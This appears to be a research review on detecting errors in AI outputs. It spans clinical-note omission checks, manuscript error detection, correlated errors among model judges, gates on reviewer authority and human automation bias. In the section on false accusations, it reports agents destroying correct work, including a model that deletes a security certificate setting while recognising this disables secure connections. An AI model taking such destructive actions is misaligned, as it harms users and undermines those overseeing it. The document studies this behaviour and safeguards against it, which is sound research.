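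The searches may have failed partly because the model had no room to reason. In an earlier search with the same restriction, GEPA had produced a prompt that told the model to list the facts in the transcript before checking the note, but the model could not properly follow it without reasoning. When the researchers later allowed the model to reason, the same prompt became one of the two methods that worked.

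### Listing the facts first

Both working methods turn "is anything missing?" into a series of questions about whether a particular fact is present. The more elaborate method does this in separate steps:

1. A model lists the important facts in the transcript, about 39 on average. It doesn't see the note, so the note can't influence the list.
2. A second model removes duplicates and unsupported facts and grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral.
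3. A third model looks for each fact in the note and labels it fully present, partly present or absent. The second model then takes another look at the absent ones.
4. The system flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

On the 47 held-out consultations, with the false-alarm rate at 2.1%, the rule about critical facts in the last step caught 20.6% of the omissions. Flagging notes that contained too small a share of the listed facts caught only 7.6% from the same labels. One missing fact among 38 changes that share by less than three percentage points, so it barely separates the two kinds of note. Sound notes contained 95.3% of the facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%.

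The other method is the single prompt from GEPA's earlier search. The model lists and checks the facts within one answer and gives the note a score. Because most sound notes scored exactly 10 out of 10, the researchers flagged anything lower, and counted a note as flagged if at least two of three runs agreed. The results on the full set of 495 pairs were:

| | Separate steps | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
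| Notes with an omission flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Notes with a critical omission flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Sound notes flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Added or altered content, paired | 66.1% | 97.8% |
| What the flag contains | The missing fact and its severity | A score below 10 |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 for one run |

The single prompt caught significantly more omissions. It is less certain that the separate steps raise fewer false alarms, because they flagged three of the 112 sound notes and the single prompt flagged seven, and these counts are small. The single prompt needs three runs to reach the rates in the table, which would cost about $0.14. Neither method works well when the rule for flagging notes is changed. If the single prompt flags only scores below 9, it catches 14.3% of the omissions. If the separate steps also flag missing facts of supporting importance, they catch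 59.0% of the omissions but flag 35.7% of the sound notes.

Clinicians can act faster on a flag from the separate steps, because they can go straight to the missing allergy. But these steps are poor at finding false statements, since an invented symptom doesn't remove any fact from the note. A team that uses them also needs a reviewer that checks the note's claims against the transcript.

Fox and colleagues then compared several versions of the reviewer to find out which part of the procedure made the difference. They used the 131 pairs from the held-out consultations that had an omission.

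| Reviewer | Omissions, paired |
|---|---|
| One score for the whole note | 57.0% |
| One score, with the list of facts in the prompt | 63.4% |
| One score, with reasoning | 67.0% |
| One score, with the list and reasoning | 69.9% |
| A separate verdict on each fact, without reasoning | 78.6% |

Having the list accounted for about a third of the gain, and giving a verdict on each fact accounted for the rest. Extra reasoning helped too, but less than the separate verdicts did. Because it also improved detection of added and altered content, it did not close the gap between the two kinds of fault.

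### How far to trust the repair

Fox and colleagues designed the fact-by-fact method and work at Composo, a company that sells tools for evaluating AI outputs. They have published the note pairs, prompts and benchmark judgements, so others can check the results. They had a physician judge ten notes on which the fact-by-fact method and the best of the eight basic designs disagreed, without telling the physician which had reached which verdict. The physician agreed with the fact-by-fact method on all ten notes, but also co-wrote the paper.

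A more serious objection is that the method resembles the way the researchers built the test. The same model listed the facts in the transcript in both cases, so the method might do well because its list matches the answer key. However, a cruder fact-by-fact reviewer that used different prompts, and a different model to list the facts, did about as well on the paired measure, so the match is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

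The severity grades are less reliable. The physician reviewed ten missing facts that the method had graded critical and at first agreed with only one of those grades. After seeing more context, the physician agreed with six and considered all ten facts clinically important. A stricter definition of "critical" would produce fewer flags of both kinds.

Neither method's original threshold worked well on notes from commercial scribes. The fact-by-fact method raised far more false alarms on them than on the constructed notes. The single prompt flagged 85.1% of the real notes with a verified omission, but also 44.2% of those in which the census had found no failure. After the researchers reset the prompt's threshold on the real notes, it caught 32.2% of the notes with a verified omission, with a false-alarm rate of 5.2%. When the fact-by-fact method flagged a note with a verified omission, at least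 one flag usually appeared to name the omitted fact (34 of 45 notes).

Both methods fail when a fact is missing from its proper place but appears elsewhere in the note. For example, the examination section may no longer record an abnormal finding that the diagnosis still mentions. Of 57 such omissions, the separate steps caught none and the single prompt caught four. Some of these omissions may not be defects, since a reader of the whole note can often still find the fact. But in 55 of the 61 cases in the full collection, the remaining mention was under a different heading, so someone who read only the section where the fact belongs would miss it. Fox and colleagues suggest checking the facts section by section, but have not tested this.

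### Errors planted in research manuscripts

Research papers are a different test because the reviewer mostly has to compare parts of the same document. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, two older open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, reviewed 55 machine-learning manuscripts containing 145 planted errors. They found 12.1% of the errors with an ordinary request for a review and 22.2% with an added instruction to cross-check the numbers, figures and references.

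The detection rate with the ordinary request depended on the model and on the kind of error:

| Planted error | Pixtral, text only | Pixtral, with figures | Qwen, text only | Qwen, with figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid statistical claim | 67% | 71% | 28% | 17% |
| Number that contradicts the results | 36% | 20% | 1% | 3% |
| Reversed trend | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The easiest errors to catch were claims such as "significantly outperforms the baseline (p = 0.08)", which a reader can spot from the sentence alone. To catch a wrong number in the abstract, the model has to compare it with a table several pages later. Providing the figures reduced detection overall, and neither model reliably found errors visible only in a figure. When the models received no figures, half of their reviews described figures anyway.

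The models' scores barely varied with the quality of a paper. Human reviewers gave an average of 3.4 out of 10 to clearly rejected papers, 5.4 to borderline ones and 6.8 to clearly accepted ones. Models given only the text gave all three groups between 7.0 and 7.2. When a model acted as editor, with the reviews and the full manuscript, its decisions matched the conference's 60.6% of the time. A rule that accepted every paper with an average score of at least 6 matched them just as often.

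*PaperAnchor* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) measures how much planted errors change a given paper's score, which these averages don't show. Nguyen and Bagci tested three newer models, Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, on 60 recent papers, changing five numbers in each to contradict the rest of the text. More than nine in ten reviews quoted at least one of the wrong numbers, yet the average score fell by less than 3.5 points out of 100. For Haiku and Sonnet, the drop was smaller than the difference between two reviews of the same unaltered paper.

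At most nine in ten reviews noticed an error, because that figure includes reviews that simply repeated a wrong number in their summary. The scores were more clearly weak, since removing the entire experiments section and every table lowered a paper's score by about 6 points with Opus, 2.5 with Sonnet and not at all with Haiku.

Correcting errors did not raise the scores either. In another part of the study, an AI agent revised 24 papers that contained planted errors. Without a check on the numbers, an average of 3.1 errors per paper remained, and a fresh review gave the papers 27.0 points. With an automatic check that recalculated every number after each edit, no errors remained, and the score was again 27.0. A review stage that releases whatever scores above a threshold would treat the two sets of papers alike. It should instead base its decision on the specific faults the review reports,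 after a person or a program has confirmed them.

### What newer models change

Recent models find far more planted errors, but how many they find still depends heavily on the instructions. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning papers. The errors included wrong numbers, faulty equations, misreported citations and general problems such as contradictions. Each model received either a one-sentence request for a referee report or a 978-line prompt with detailed checking instructions. The table shows the share of errors found.

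| Model | Astrophysics, one sentence | Astrophysics, detailed | Machine learning, one sentence | Machine learning, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% | 63.9% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% | 43.9% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% | 11.1% | 51.1% |

The errors and papers differ from those in the earlier manuscript study, so the rates are not directly comparable. Still, a rise from 12% to over 60% with an ordinary request is probably too large for the choice of errors to explain. Gemini 3.1 Pro, also a recent model, did no better than the old ones when it got only a general request. The instructions need not be very long, since GPT-5.5 found 68.9% and 76.1% of the errors in the two fields with a shorter version.

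Citation errors were still hard to find. With the detailed prompt, GPT-5.5 found 80% of the wrong numbers in astrophysics but only 18% of the misreported citations, which often can't be recognised without reading the cited paper. Zubeldia and colleagues also tested their own system, Skepthical, which has to retrieve the cited papers and check the claims against them. It found 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system found more than 26.7%. The coding agent Claude Code could also have downloaded the cited papers but never did, so giving a model access to the sources may not be enough. Retrieval brought no clear advantage in machine learning, perhaps because the models had already learned more of that literature.

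For most systems, fewer than 10% of the flags on unaltered papers were clearly wrong. This is a share of flags, not a false-alarm rate. Flags about mathematics were much less reliable, with 30% wrong in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. Models made nearly all of these judgements, and a person checked the detection results for only one paper.

Going through a document item by item also seems to help newer models. Nguyen and Bagci had agents check the numbers in AI-written papers against the underlying data. People recalculated 122 of those numbers by hand and found 16 errors. Claude Sonnet 5.5 caught four of the 16, with no false alarms, when it only had to flag wrong numbers. When it had to give every number a probability of being wrong, it caught nine, with ten false alarms. Part of the gain came from a looser threshold for counting a number as wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 caught 12 when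 it also gave every number a probability, again with ten false alarms. Some of the errors it missed were in numbers it had never listed.

None of these tests measures whether newer models notice missing facts in a text. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tested a related skill with images by removing a particular part of an object and asking nine recent models whether that part was visible. Even though the question named the part to look for, the models correctly answered no in 40% to 70% of cases, compared with 97.6% for people.

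## Independent reviewers, combined reviewers and wrong corrections

One model reviewer misses many faults. Adding a second helps more when the two miss different faults.

Suppose two reviewers each miss 30% of defects. If their misses are independent, the second reviewer misses 30% of what the first one let through, so together they miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. If they miss exactly the same defects, together they still miss 30%.

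Most pairs fall somewhere in between. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the share that both reviewers miss:

joint misses = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. For two reviewers who each miss 30%, this comes to 0.09 + 0.21ρ.

Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge whether claims were true, and read the verdicts from small classifiers trained on the models' internal activations. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.36 when they came from the same family and 0.26 when they came from different families. If each model had a miss rate of 30%, pairing models from different families would lower the rate of joint misses only from 16.6% to 14.5%. In the experiment, both models accepted 9.8% of false claims in same-family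 pairs and 8.9% in mixed pairs. With another type of classifier, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs.

A reviewer's accuracy can therefore matter more than whether it comes from a different family. By the same formula, if the added reviewer came from the same family but missed only 20% of defects, the reviewers together would miss 12.6%, fewer than with a less accurate reviewer from another family.

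Without an answer key, a team can't tell shared mistakes from correct agreement. Gorbett and colleagues partly solve this by asking models about opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If two models accept both claims, they have certainly made the same mistake. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers are consistent and the check misses the mistake.

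### How often models make the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On another leaderboard with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

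Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Mistakes in the answer key may explain part of this, since two accurate models could both give the right answer and both be marked wrong. Still, a team can't assume that two leading models from different companies will make different errors.

Models also tend to favour their own text. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight recent models each answered 620 questions from US physicians and then ranked all eight answers without knowing which model had written each one. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other models did, by an average of 1.22 places out of eight. Identifying the model behind each answer reduced the bias by 0.09 places. The measure compares different judges' rankings of the same answer, so a model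 doesn't appear biased merely for writing good answers. But it compares models with each other, not with physicians, so it can't show which judge was right.

The cause is less clear. A judge may accept its own wrong answer simply because the question is hard, so *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) recommends checking whether the judge is equally lenient towards wrong answers from a model of similar ability. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the comparison by having ten models judge sets of story constraints selected from a shared list. Without labels, self-preference disappeared. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another model's lowered it, regardless of which model had made it. Hiding which model produced an output therefore removes one source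 of bias, although the medical study suggests that some bias remains.

### Self-review, a fresh session and a different model

The simplest way to review a model's output is to ask the model to check it in the same conversation, but this may not work well. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), models often failed to correct an error in their own output but corrected the same error when it came from someone else. Adding a word such as "However" after the error made a correction more likely, so the models had some ability to correct it that they were not using.

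Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested whether reviewing in a fresh session helps. Cross-Context Review gives the reviewer the finished artifact and a standard checklist, but not the conversation that produced the artifact. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 artifacts in Korean: ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Five errors were then planted in each. For example, a function for counting business days treated Saturday as a working day.

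The same model reviewed every artifact three times under each of four conditions. In a follow-up, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), models from other developers reviewed the same artifacts. The table shows the main results. Precision is the share of reported problems that matched a planted error, so a correct report of some other fault lowers the reviewer's precision.

| Reviewer | What it saw | Errors found | Precision | F1 |
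|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, same conversation | Whole conversation | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Claude, second review in the same conversation | Conversation and first review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |
| Claude, fresh session | Request and artifact | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Claude, Cross-Context Review | Artifact only | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Artifact only | 23.9% | 34.2% | 27.0% |
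| GPT-5.4 | Artifact only | 39.8% | 27.5% | 32.1% |

Cross-Context Review had a significantly higher F1 than a second review in the same conversation, but its F1 was not significantly higher than that of a single self-review. The first version of Song's paper reported an advantage over self-review, based on the first of the three runs. In the second run, self-review did better. Song later excluded the third self-review run because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the results file, so it was unclear whether they were the model's real output.

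The scoring is also rough. A program matched findings to the planted errors by line number and keywords, and it could credit a finding that was on the right line but described the wrong problem. The fresh sessions mostly wrote in English while the answer key was in Korean, which may have lowered their scores. Given these weaknesses, the experiment supports using a fresh session for a second review, but not the broader claim that a fresh session beats one self-review.

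Changing the model had a clearer effect when Song combined two reviews. In the first run, one Cross-Context Review found 56 of the 150 errors and one GPT-5.4 review found 64. Both found 35 of the same errors, so together they found 85 (56.7%). Two Cross-Context Reviews by Claude together found 64 (42.7%), the same number as the GPT-5.4 review alone.

Claude and GPT-5.4 missed the same 65 errors, or 43.3%. If their misses had been independent, the overlap would have been 35.9%. The correlation between their misses is about 0.31, within the range that Gorbett and colleagues found in a very different task.

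The gain may not have come from using two different models. GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer on its own. On the 29 artifacts where the comparison was possible, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference well within chance. The 56.7% was also the highest result among the possible mixed pairs; the lowest was 44.7%. The lightweight Gemini model did no better than Claude reviewing itself, even though it came from another developer.

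The best choice of reviewer may also depend on the material. On code, Claude's fresh sessions had the highest F1, at 40.7%, compared with 29.8% for GPT-5.4 with the same information. On tutorials, GPT-5.4 scored higher, at 40.7% compared with 24.5%. Song did not test these differences for significance.

### Panels that vote and panels that pool

A panel can vote and flag an output only if most reviewers object, or it can pool its reviewers' findings and pass on every fault that any of them reports.

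Voting works well if the reviewers make independent mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families. For 1,000 pairs of sentences, each model decided whether the first sentence supported the second, contradicted it or did neither, much like a reviewer checking a claim against a source. The number of independent votes that a panel of k judges is worth is roughly

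effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where φ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was worth about 2.2 votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6.

The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Of the panel's unanimous votes, 9.1% were wrong. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable minority readings.

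The same problem occurs on questions with definite answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Even better methods of choosing among the answers can't recover a correct answer that no model gave. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that 17 models all failed the same 5.2% of problems in one mathematics benchmark, so no method of choosing among their answers could score above 94.8%. It found no such failures among 130 difficult science questions.

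Pooling works better for finding errors, because a fault that only one reviewer notices stays on the list. In Litvak's test, which used 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers, the best system, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, found 71 errors, and the worst, a commercial review tool, found 30. All the systems together found 93. The general-purpose models together found 91, and the two commercial tools added only two more. Running the same model three times added nothing, which suggests that the gain came from differences between systems rather than extra attempts.

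All seven errors that no system found were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without it, a reader should ask whether the authors ran other analyses and left them out, but no system's output raised that question.

The systems were far from independent, since all of them missed the same seven errors out of 100. If the 11 systems in Litvak's ranking had missed errors independently at their measured rates, all of them would have missed only about one error in 6,500. Some of the 11 were versions of the same model, and some errors were harder than others for every system.

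Litvak did not measure false alarms, so we don't know how many came with the gain from pooling. The 11 systems produced 3,641 comments on the ten papers, or about 364 per paper before removing duplicates, and someone would have to read them to find out which were correct. Pooling also increases the share of sound outputs that are wrongly flagged. If five reviewers each wrongly flag 5% of sound outputs, and their mistakes are independent, a pool that counts a flag from any reviewer will wrongly flag 23%.

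### Misleading notes from other tools

Reviewers often receive other information along with the output, such as a report from an earlier check. A wrong report can mislead a reviewer that would have found the fault without it.

Liu and Gao (2026) studied this with C and C++ code in *Trusting the Tool*. They gave models functions with a known security flaw, as well as the repaired versions, and asked whether each was vulnerable. The functions came with notes in the style of a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. Some notes were true, and others were false in a way the model could discover by reading the code. According to one false note, a value "is checked before this access (line 12)", but line 12 only returned an error code.

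False assurances reduced accuracy more than false alarms did. The model deepseek-chat recognised 75% of the vulnerable functions when the notes were true, and 64% when they falsely stated that the missing check was there. For four of seven models tested later, the share fell by 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms on repaired functions did not significantly reduce accuracy for any model, and deepseek-chat's accuracy rose from 67% to 79%.

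The models' answers suggest why. When a note said that a check was missing, deepseek-chat usually looked for the check, found it and disputed the note. It disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances, which it often did not check. Yet when the researchers asked it in a separate request to verify each claim, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances.

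Telling the reviewer to be sceptical did not reliably help. An instruction to treat assurances as unverified claims raised accuracy from 64% to 82% on the functions used to develop it, but the gain on new functions was small and could be chance. It worked better to verify each note in a separate request and then show the reviewer which notes the code contradicted. On new functions, this raised deepseek-chat's detection rate when it was given false assurances from 54% to 66%. A second model's rate rose from 78% to 84%, which could be chance.

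The experiment covers only notes about code, but its result is a reason to be careful about passing one reviewer's conclusions to the next. A note that a section has already passed review may do more harm than a false alarm about that section. Lijo's AI reviewer also missed more wrong figures when told that errors were rare.

### Reviews that break correct work

In the cases discussed so far, a false alarm has only wasted someone's time. If the reviewer can edit the output, or the drafting model acts on every comment, a false alarm can also introduce a defect into a sound output.

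In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted both effects on 116 programming problems. One model wrote a program, and a reviewer read it without running it and submitted a final version. Hidden tests then showed which programs worked before and after the review.

| Writer | Reviewer | Programs fixed | Programs broken | Passed before | Passed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
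| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 | 5 | 71.6% | 89.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 | 6 | 71.6% | 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 3 | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 | 13 | 91.4% | 82.8% |

Review by a different model helped when Claude reviewed GPT-5.5's work but did harm when GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's. In one of the harmful cases, GPT-5.5 replaced Claude's working solution with a new design that failed the tests.

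The effect depends on how many drafts are wrong to begin with. If a share q of drafts is wrong, and the reviewer fixes a share f of these and breaks a share b of the correct ones, then review helps only if

qf > (1 − q)b

When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, it fixed three of the ten wrong ones and broke 13 of the 106 correct ones. At those rates, review would fix more programs than it broke only if more than about 29% of the drafts were wrong, and 9% of Claude's were. The threshold is rough because it is based on only ten wrong programs. GPT-5.5 also had to submit a complete program every time, and telling it to decide first whether the draft needed any change might have prevented some of the damage.

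Models can also damage their own work when someone else wrongly criticises it. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) built 365 tasks in which an agent started with correct work and then received a message blaming that work for a later problem. The files contained evidence supporting the work, but the facts needed to settle the matter were in systems the agent couldn't access. The right response was to leave the work alone and ask for more information.

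Across 14 recent models, agents damaged the work in between 12.5% (Claude Sonnet 5) and 60.1% (MiniMax-M2.7) of runs. Agents sometimes did this even after finding evidence against the change. In one task, a manager blamed an approved security certificate setting for an error. GPT-5.6-Sol recognised that the setting had no replacement and that deleting it would disable secure connections, but deleted it anyway.

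Mao and colleagues then tested several safeguards on two of the models, which together had damaged the work in 41.9% of runs. A rule that the agent must present new, checkable evidence before undoing verified work reduced this share to 13.2%. A gate that blocked destructive actions until the agent cited such evidence or a user confirmed the action reduced it to 11.9%. A version of the gate that activated only when the agent seemed to be giving in to a false accusation reduced it to 10.8%.

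All the accusations in the test were false, so an agent that ignored every complaint would have had a perfect score. The results don't show how often the safeguards would prevent an agent from fixing a real fault.

### A gate for the reviewer

*Who May Overrule the Agent?* (Ali, 2026) measured both the damage a gate prevents and the repairs it blocks. An agent proposed one of seven options, and a reviewer examined the proposal and made its own recommendation. The task was to choose the best option that satisfied a fixed condition, such as a budget limit.

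Ali compared two ways of using the same recommendation from a reviewer. Under broad authority, the recommendation always replaced the proposal. Under the gate, it replaced the proposal only if the reviewer correctly showed that the proposal broke the condition and that the replacement satisfied it. A program checked the reviewer's figures against the task data.

The table shows what the gate changed for two small open models. Each count is out of 96 proposals of that kind.

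| Task | Reviewer | Correct choices saved | Repairs of violations blocked | Other improvements blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policies, one permitted option | Qwen | 8 | 2 | Not tested |
| Policies, one permitted option | Mistral | 5 | 0 | Not tested |
| Policies, several permitted options | Qwen | 85 | 0 | 2 |
| Policies, several permitted options | Mistral | 85 | 0 | 6 |
| Public projects | Qwen | 57 | 2 | 49 |
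| Public projects | Mistral | 39 | 0 | 84 |

The gate necessarily preserved every correct choice, because it never allows a change to a proposal that satisfies the condition. Without the gate, both reviewers would have made 85 of the 96 correct proposals wrong in the experiment when several policies were permitted.

For the same reason, the gate blocks every attempt to improve a proposal that is permitted but not the best. This hardly mattered for policies, because the reviewers seldom found the best option. They often found it on the public-project tasks, where the gate blocked 84 of Mistral's improvements and protected 39 correct choices. For the gate to produce more correct results than broad authority, at least 46% of the proposals that satisfied the condition would have had to be correct before review when Qwen was the reviewer, and at least 68% when Mistral was.

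Ali also let the models make their own proposals on the policy tasks. With broad authority, Qwen's review corrected two wrong choices and spoiled seven correct ones. With the gate, it corrected one and spoiled none. Mistral's review corrected six and spoiled four with broad authority, and the gate blocked all ten changes. A team that cares most about avoiding violations might still choose the gate for Mistral, but it would give up six corrections to prevent four errors.

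A gate was still needed when the reviewer had an explicit choice to keep, replace or escalate the proposal. In this test, Qwen kept all 48 correct proposals, but it also kept 19 of the 48 that broke the condition. Mistral replaced all 48 correct proposals with worse ones. Neither model escalated any proposals.

The gate also needs a condition that a program can check, such as a budget limit. A program usually cannot check whether a paragraph is misleading. Ali suggests having the reviewer correct provable violations itself and send other proposed changes to a person or another vote, but did not test this.

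## People who review drafts before release

To correct a defect in a draft, a reviewer has to complete four steps. For example, a clinician about to sign the AI scribe's note that listed nifedipine instead of ibuprofen has to notice that the drug name needs checking, find out what the patient said, judge that the note is wrong, and correct the name everywhere it appears, including in any letter based on the note. If each step succeeded 80% of the time, the reviewer would remove only 41% of defects.

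Automation bias makes errors harder to notice, because a reviewer who expects the draft to be right has no reason to stop at any particular word. It can also lead the reviewer to trust the draft over contrary evidence. Errors are also harder to notice when they are rare, because attention drifts when one draft after another is sound. Time pressure mostly cuts into the search for evidence, since reading a sentence takes seconds but finding the matching passage in a recording can take minutes. Without the recording, a clinician can only judge whether a sentence is plausible, and a mention of nifedipine would seem plausible because many patients take it.

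### Twenty physicians and four faulty drafts

Biro and colleagues tested the whole review task in a simulation published in 2025, which the PcMED Project summarises in *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* Patient portals are websites where patients can write to their doctors, and some hospitals use language models to draft the replies. In the simulation, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area received 18 patient messages, each with an AI-generated draft reply. The researchers had planted errors in four of the drafts. The physicians could edit each draft before "sending" it, and the researchers checked whether the edits removed the errors.

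For each error, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to address it adequately. On average, a physician missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one physician corrected all four. Depending on the error, 35% to 45% of the physicians sent the faulty draft unedited.

Many of the physicians who missed an error had therefore edited the draft. Even using the figures with the smallest gap, a 65% miss rate and 45% of drafts sent unedited, physicians edited a fifth of the faulty drafts but sent them with the error still in place. A hospital that counted edits as evidence of careful review would have been wrong about those drafts.

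The physicians' opinions were no better a guide. Afterwards, 75% of them agreed that the drafts were safe to use, 90% that they were trustworthy and 95% that they were helpful.

With only 20 participants, these rates are imprecise. If seven of 20 physicians correct an error, the 95% interval for the true catch rate is about 18% to 57%. Four errors are also too few to represent the range of mistakes a model can make. All the physicians worked from AI drafts, so the experiment can't show whether they would have made fewer mistakes writing the replies themselves.

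The simulated setting could have affected the results in either direction. The physicians were not writing to their own patients, and a missed error had no consequences, so they may have been less careful than usual. But they also knew they were in a study, and errors were common, at four drafts in 18, which may have made them more alert. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in real pilots used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of the ones they used. Clinicians may be more selective in practice than in the simulation, although the number of edits again doesn't show how many errors they found.

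### Following wrong advice

The message experiment shows that the physicians missed errors, but it doesn't isolate the influence of the AI. Experiments that give the same kind of reader both right and wrong advice come closer to isolating it. In one that Sánchez describes, 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. For each mammogram, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the readers reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

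The least experienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced readers did better, at 82.3% and 45.5%, but were still wrong more than half the time after a wrong suggestion. The gap between the two rates overstates how much wrong suggestions reduced accuracy compared with reading alone, because correct suggestions probably raised accuracy. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than those of a system in clinical use would be.

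In a smaller study that did include unaided reading, ten breast-screening readers in the UK's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI had missed, the readers detected a median of 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. They seem to have taken the absence of a prompt as reassurance. Similarly, false assurances misled the code reviewers tested by Liu and Gao more than false alarms did.

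People defer to other people as well as to machines. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' diagnostic accuracy about equally whether it was attributed to an AI system or a human expert. Reviewers might therefore read a junior doctor's draft as uncritically as a model's.

Training does not reliably protect reviewers either. In a randomised trial, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six cases and could consult a language model. For half of the physicians, the model's suggestions contained serious errors in three of the cases, and these physicians reasoned less accurately than the others. Since everyone had taken the course, the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done even worse.

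### When faults are rare

All of these experiments used far more errors than a good system would produce. Rarity makes errors harder to find, as Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed in 2005 by having people search images for a target. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that participants missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Researchers have since found this low-prevalence effect in searches for letters, road hazards, weapons in luggage and cancers in mammograms. Trained radiologists and airport security officers show it too.

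Reviewers may miss rare errors because they give up each search sooner when they seldom find anything, or because their minds wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of displays, and attribute most misses of the rare targets to lapses of attention. A reviewer who gives up early needs a reason to continue, while one whose mind has wandered may need a break.

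Because of this effect, a reviewer's catch rate may fall as the drafts improve, though fewer defects can still escape overall. At the miss rates that Wolfe and colleagues found, if 50% of outputs were defective, 3.5% of all outputs would be defective and missed by the reviewer. If 1% were defective, 0.3% would be. A 50-fold drop in defects would therefore reduce escaped defects only about 12-fold.

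These figures come from searches of images. Reading a document is a different task, because the reviewer follows an argument and often doesn't know what the fault will look like. That could make rare faults in text even easier to miss, but these studies can't show whether it does.

### Dictated notes before and after review

Human review can still remove a large share of faults. In *For the record*, a review of AI tools that write clinical notes, O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) report that review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. They give the figure while discussing how clinicians edit and approve drafts, which suggests that the clinicians were responsible for the reduction.

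*Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) examined 217 notes that 144 physicians had dictated in 2016 at two US health organisations. Software turned each recording into text, a professional transcriptionist edited the text, and the physician then reviewed and signed it. The researchers compared all three versions with a careful transcript of the recording, and they credited most of the improvement to the transcriptionists rather than the physicians. They called an error clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone interpreted the note and so affect the patient's care, directly or through problems such as billing errors.

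| Version of the note | Errors per 100 words | Notes with a clinically significant error | Clinically significant errors in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 7.4 | 138 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 0.4 | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
| Signed by the physician | 0.3 | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

The percentages that O'Kane and colleagues quote, 63.6% and 7.8%, are the shares of notes with at least one clinically significant error before and after review. Most of the fall came before the physician saw the note. The number of clinically significant errors fell by 91% after the transcriptionists' work, and the number remaining fell by 49% after the physicians'. These two rates aren't directly comparable, because the physicians received only the errors that the transcriptionists had missed. But a hospital that removes the transcriptionist and leaves the physician to check the machine's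 draft can't expect the same overall fall.

The transcriptionists also had better conditions for the work, because editing was their job and they had the recording. The physicians had dictated the notes themselves, but half of them signed more than 23 hours after getting the text back, and the average delay was four and a half days. By then, some may have had only a vague memory to check the text against.

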